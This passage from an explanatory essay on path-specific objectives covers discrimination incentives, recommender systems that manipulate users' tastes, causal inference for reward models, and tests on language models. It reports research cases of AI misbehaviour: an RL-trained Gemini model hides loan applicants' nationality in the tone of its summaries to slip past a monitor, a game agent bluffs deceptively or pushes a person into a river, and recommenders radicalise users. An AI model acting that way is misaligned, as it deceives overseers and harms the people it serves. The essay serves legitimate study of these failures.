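In discrimination, the concern is that a personal trait influences the decision, instead of the decision influencing a person. Everitt and colleagues use the same diagrams for both. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would, in at least some circumstances, decide differently when that variable changed. They relate this to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's sensitive attribute, and everything it influences, had been different:

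P(D_{a′} = d | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

Here a is the person's actual attribute, a′ is any alternative, o is what the decision-maker observes, and D_{a′} is the decision that would have been made under a′. An attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair. The theorem thus distinguishes unfairness that is only possible from unfairness that training rewards.

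In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. A model could treat women differently, but this would not make it more accurate, whereas the most accurate model has to respond to race through the school. Adding an applicant's race as an input would not improve that model's predictions, so this isn't proxy discrimination as Prince and Schwarcz define it.

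Everitt and colleagues suggest withholding the school from the predictor, which removes the response incentive. But race would then help to predict grades, so the incentive would return if another input revealed race.

Predictions can also be unfair when the labels are fair. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, call this introduced unfairness and measure it by how much wider the gap between two groups is in the predictions than in the labels. In one example, women and men do equally well in a final music exam, but the model's only input is an earlier test, which 10% of talented women and no talented men fail. The best predictor under squared error scores women 0.04 lower than men on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding gender as an input closes the gap, because the model can then correct for the test's bias.

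Ashurst and colleagues prove that adding the attribute removes this incentive whenever the best prediction under the loss function is the average label, as with squared error. The guarantee does not cover yes-or-no predictions. Suppose 51% of maths graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass a hiring test, and 80% of men but only 20% of women studied maths. Men's pass rate is then 1.2 percentage points higher than women's. A model that must predict "pass" or "fail" predicts "pass" for every maths graduate and "fail" for every statistics graduate, which widens the gap to 60 points.

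### What the designer has to know

A forbidden effect can move to a route that the designer has allowed. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, reviewers value maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points each, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians. A model given only the degree has no direct route from gender to its prediction, yet it predicts 5.6 for mathematicians and 4.4 for statisticians. Part of the penalty on women now passes through the degree, even though the degree looks like a fair criterion.

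Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raise a similar objection in *Counterfactual control incentives* to an early version of the recommender design, from *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020). They imagine a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent, who wins with either a longsword or a flashy, expensive mace that is no better. The player then buys whichever weapon won. The match changes the player's opinion of the weapons, which is the forbidden route, and the player's skill with them, which is allowed. Because both always change together, it is impossible to tell from sales data which one leads to the purchase. If the model attributes the purchase to skill, holding opinion fixed changes nothing and the game keeps promoting the mace. Data from players whose skill and opinion diverge could settle the question, but those players may be unusual.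 One example is an artist who buys the mace for its looks.

The designer also has to estimate how the delicate variable would develop without the system's influence. Farquhar and colleagues offer three methods: simulating a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how the variable normally develops, or freezing it at its current value. In the two-week example, angry posts score higher again if the designer estimates that interest in them would exceed 70% without that influence. The estimate could be that high if the designer used an existing recommender that already promotes anger as the default. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting clicks from posts that users saw individually, so that earlier posts have not shaped their responses. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post replies that this would leave much less data to learn from.

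Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific effect, because it combines posts from one history with tastes from another, and no user lives through both. A simulator can produce the combination, but only as accurately as it models people. Researchers also have no agreed standard for which influence to forbid. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change, and finds that each either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

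A learned reward adds the problem of working out why raters preferred an answer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out assumptions under which we can infer from preference data what causes a preference. One is that the people who judge one kind of answer don't differ systematically from those who judge another. Chatbot data often violate this assumption because users judge answers to their own prompts. Doctors, for example, ask technical questions and may also prefer technical answers.

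Another assumption is that every combination of the relevant features occurs in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on artificial preferences that gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following a weight of ¾. They varied the correlation between the two features in the training data, then tested the models on answers where the correlation was negative. Accuracy was 64.5% when the features were uncorrelated in training, but 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. On new examples with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the problem. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset they drew on.

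Every combination of the two features had at least some examples in this experiment, so enough data could in principle have separated them. The researchers still favour collecting different data, with developers deliberately varying one feature at a time, as in the counterfactual pairs for length. A designer needs to know which feature earned a score to subtract only the part that came through a forbidden route.

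### Effects that earn nothing

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a path-specific objective doesn't penalise the agent for changing tastes, so the agent may still change them by accident. Their method is safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but not when handled clumsily. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable because people already face influence from many directions, but concede that stability is hard to prove.

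The paper that proposed the path-specific objective tested it in a simulated recommender system. Neural networks chose among ten kinds of article for ten kinds of user, and users grew to like whatever they saw more. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst. Using the path-specific objective to rank the recommenders slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningful harm to accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Tastes still drifted, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people what they like, which makes them like it more. They also drifted somewhat when the recommendations were random.

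The agent can also benefit from its accidents. In a second test, an agent had to reach an ice cream before it melted. The long path earned 1 point and the short path earned 10, but a person blocked the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person, while the path-specific agent took the long path. When the researchers made 10% of the path-specific agent's actions random, it sometimes pushed the person by mistake and then took the short path. They consider such adaptation desirable in many cases, since the agent responds to a change it did not seek.

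Carey's team replied to Armstrong and Gorman that a variable without a control incentive is not necessarily safe. They added "instrumental" to that term to distinguish a means to a goal from a side effect. A further reply described the problem as more dangerous than that, because the agent can learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues later acknowledged such a case, in which the posts a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them.

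In the two-week example, if the user had clicked on 55% of angry posts from the start, either objective would have favored those posts. The method prevents manipulation that sacrifices clicks now to gain more later by changing the user, but it doesn't prevent harm from giving users what they already want.

Cutting a route can also remove useful influence. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, a weak player could bluff by defending instead of retreating. Avoiding an attack was worth 2 points and an honest retreat 1, so an ordinary agent bluffed. Once training excluded the effect of the opponent's reaction, the agent retreated honestly. In the second game, the agent could earn points only by informing another player, so cutting that route left it with nothing to learn. A chatbot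 would face the same difficulty if its developers cut every route through the user's beliefs, because teaching and deception both work by changing those beliefs.

### Tests on language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, applies a related method to language-model agents. It trains each step only on that step's own reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Rewards from later steps are not used to train earlier ones, which cuts every causal path through the future rather than a path through one chosen variable.

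One of their tests resembles the cases of deleted attributes. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In this artificial data, the correct decision always followed nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hid nationality in the tone of its summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. Under MONA, a later correct decision did not add to the reward for the rewrite, so the model had no incentive to pass on the hint. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and swapping the nationality in an application did not affect its performance.

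The proxy returned when the researchers instead calculated the first step's approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using the result. A successful loan decision then rewarded the summary again, so the model relearned to convey nationality through tone. Approval therefore has to come from judging the step itself, without looking at its outcome.

MONA's developers point out that it doesn't address flattery within a single answer, because there is no later step to cut off. They also don't recommend it for current systems, because it may reduce performance. Other recent papers apply causal diagrams to language models' rewards or outputs. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a reward model to be insensitive to spurious factors such as length, and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens the link between the intention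 behind a prompt and the score. Both change which features the reward responds to. *Resist and Update* (2026) comes closer to the idea of an untouched course. It holds a model's answer, confidence and caveats to what the same model would have reported without pressure, while still letting real evidence change them. The method worked in three model families and on a test of sycophancy, but it adjusts the model's internal activations during use and doesn't change the reward.

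None of these four studies trains a chatbot on a path-specific version of a reward learned from human preferences. For flattery, such a reward would have to estimate how a rater would have judged the same answer if it had not pleased them. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), which uses forbidden paths to audit language models that simulate users, says the assumptions needed to isolate a path-specific effect cannot be tested in its setting because the variables along the path are hidden. A rater's pleasure at being flattered is also a hidden variable.
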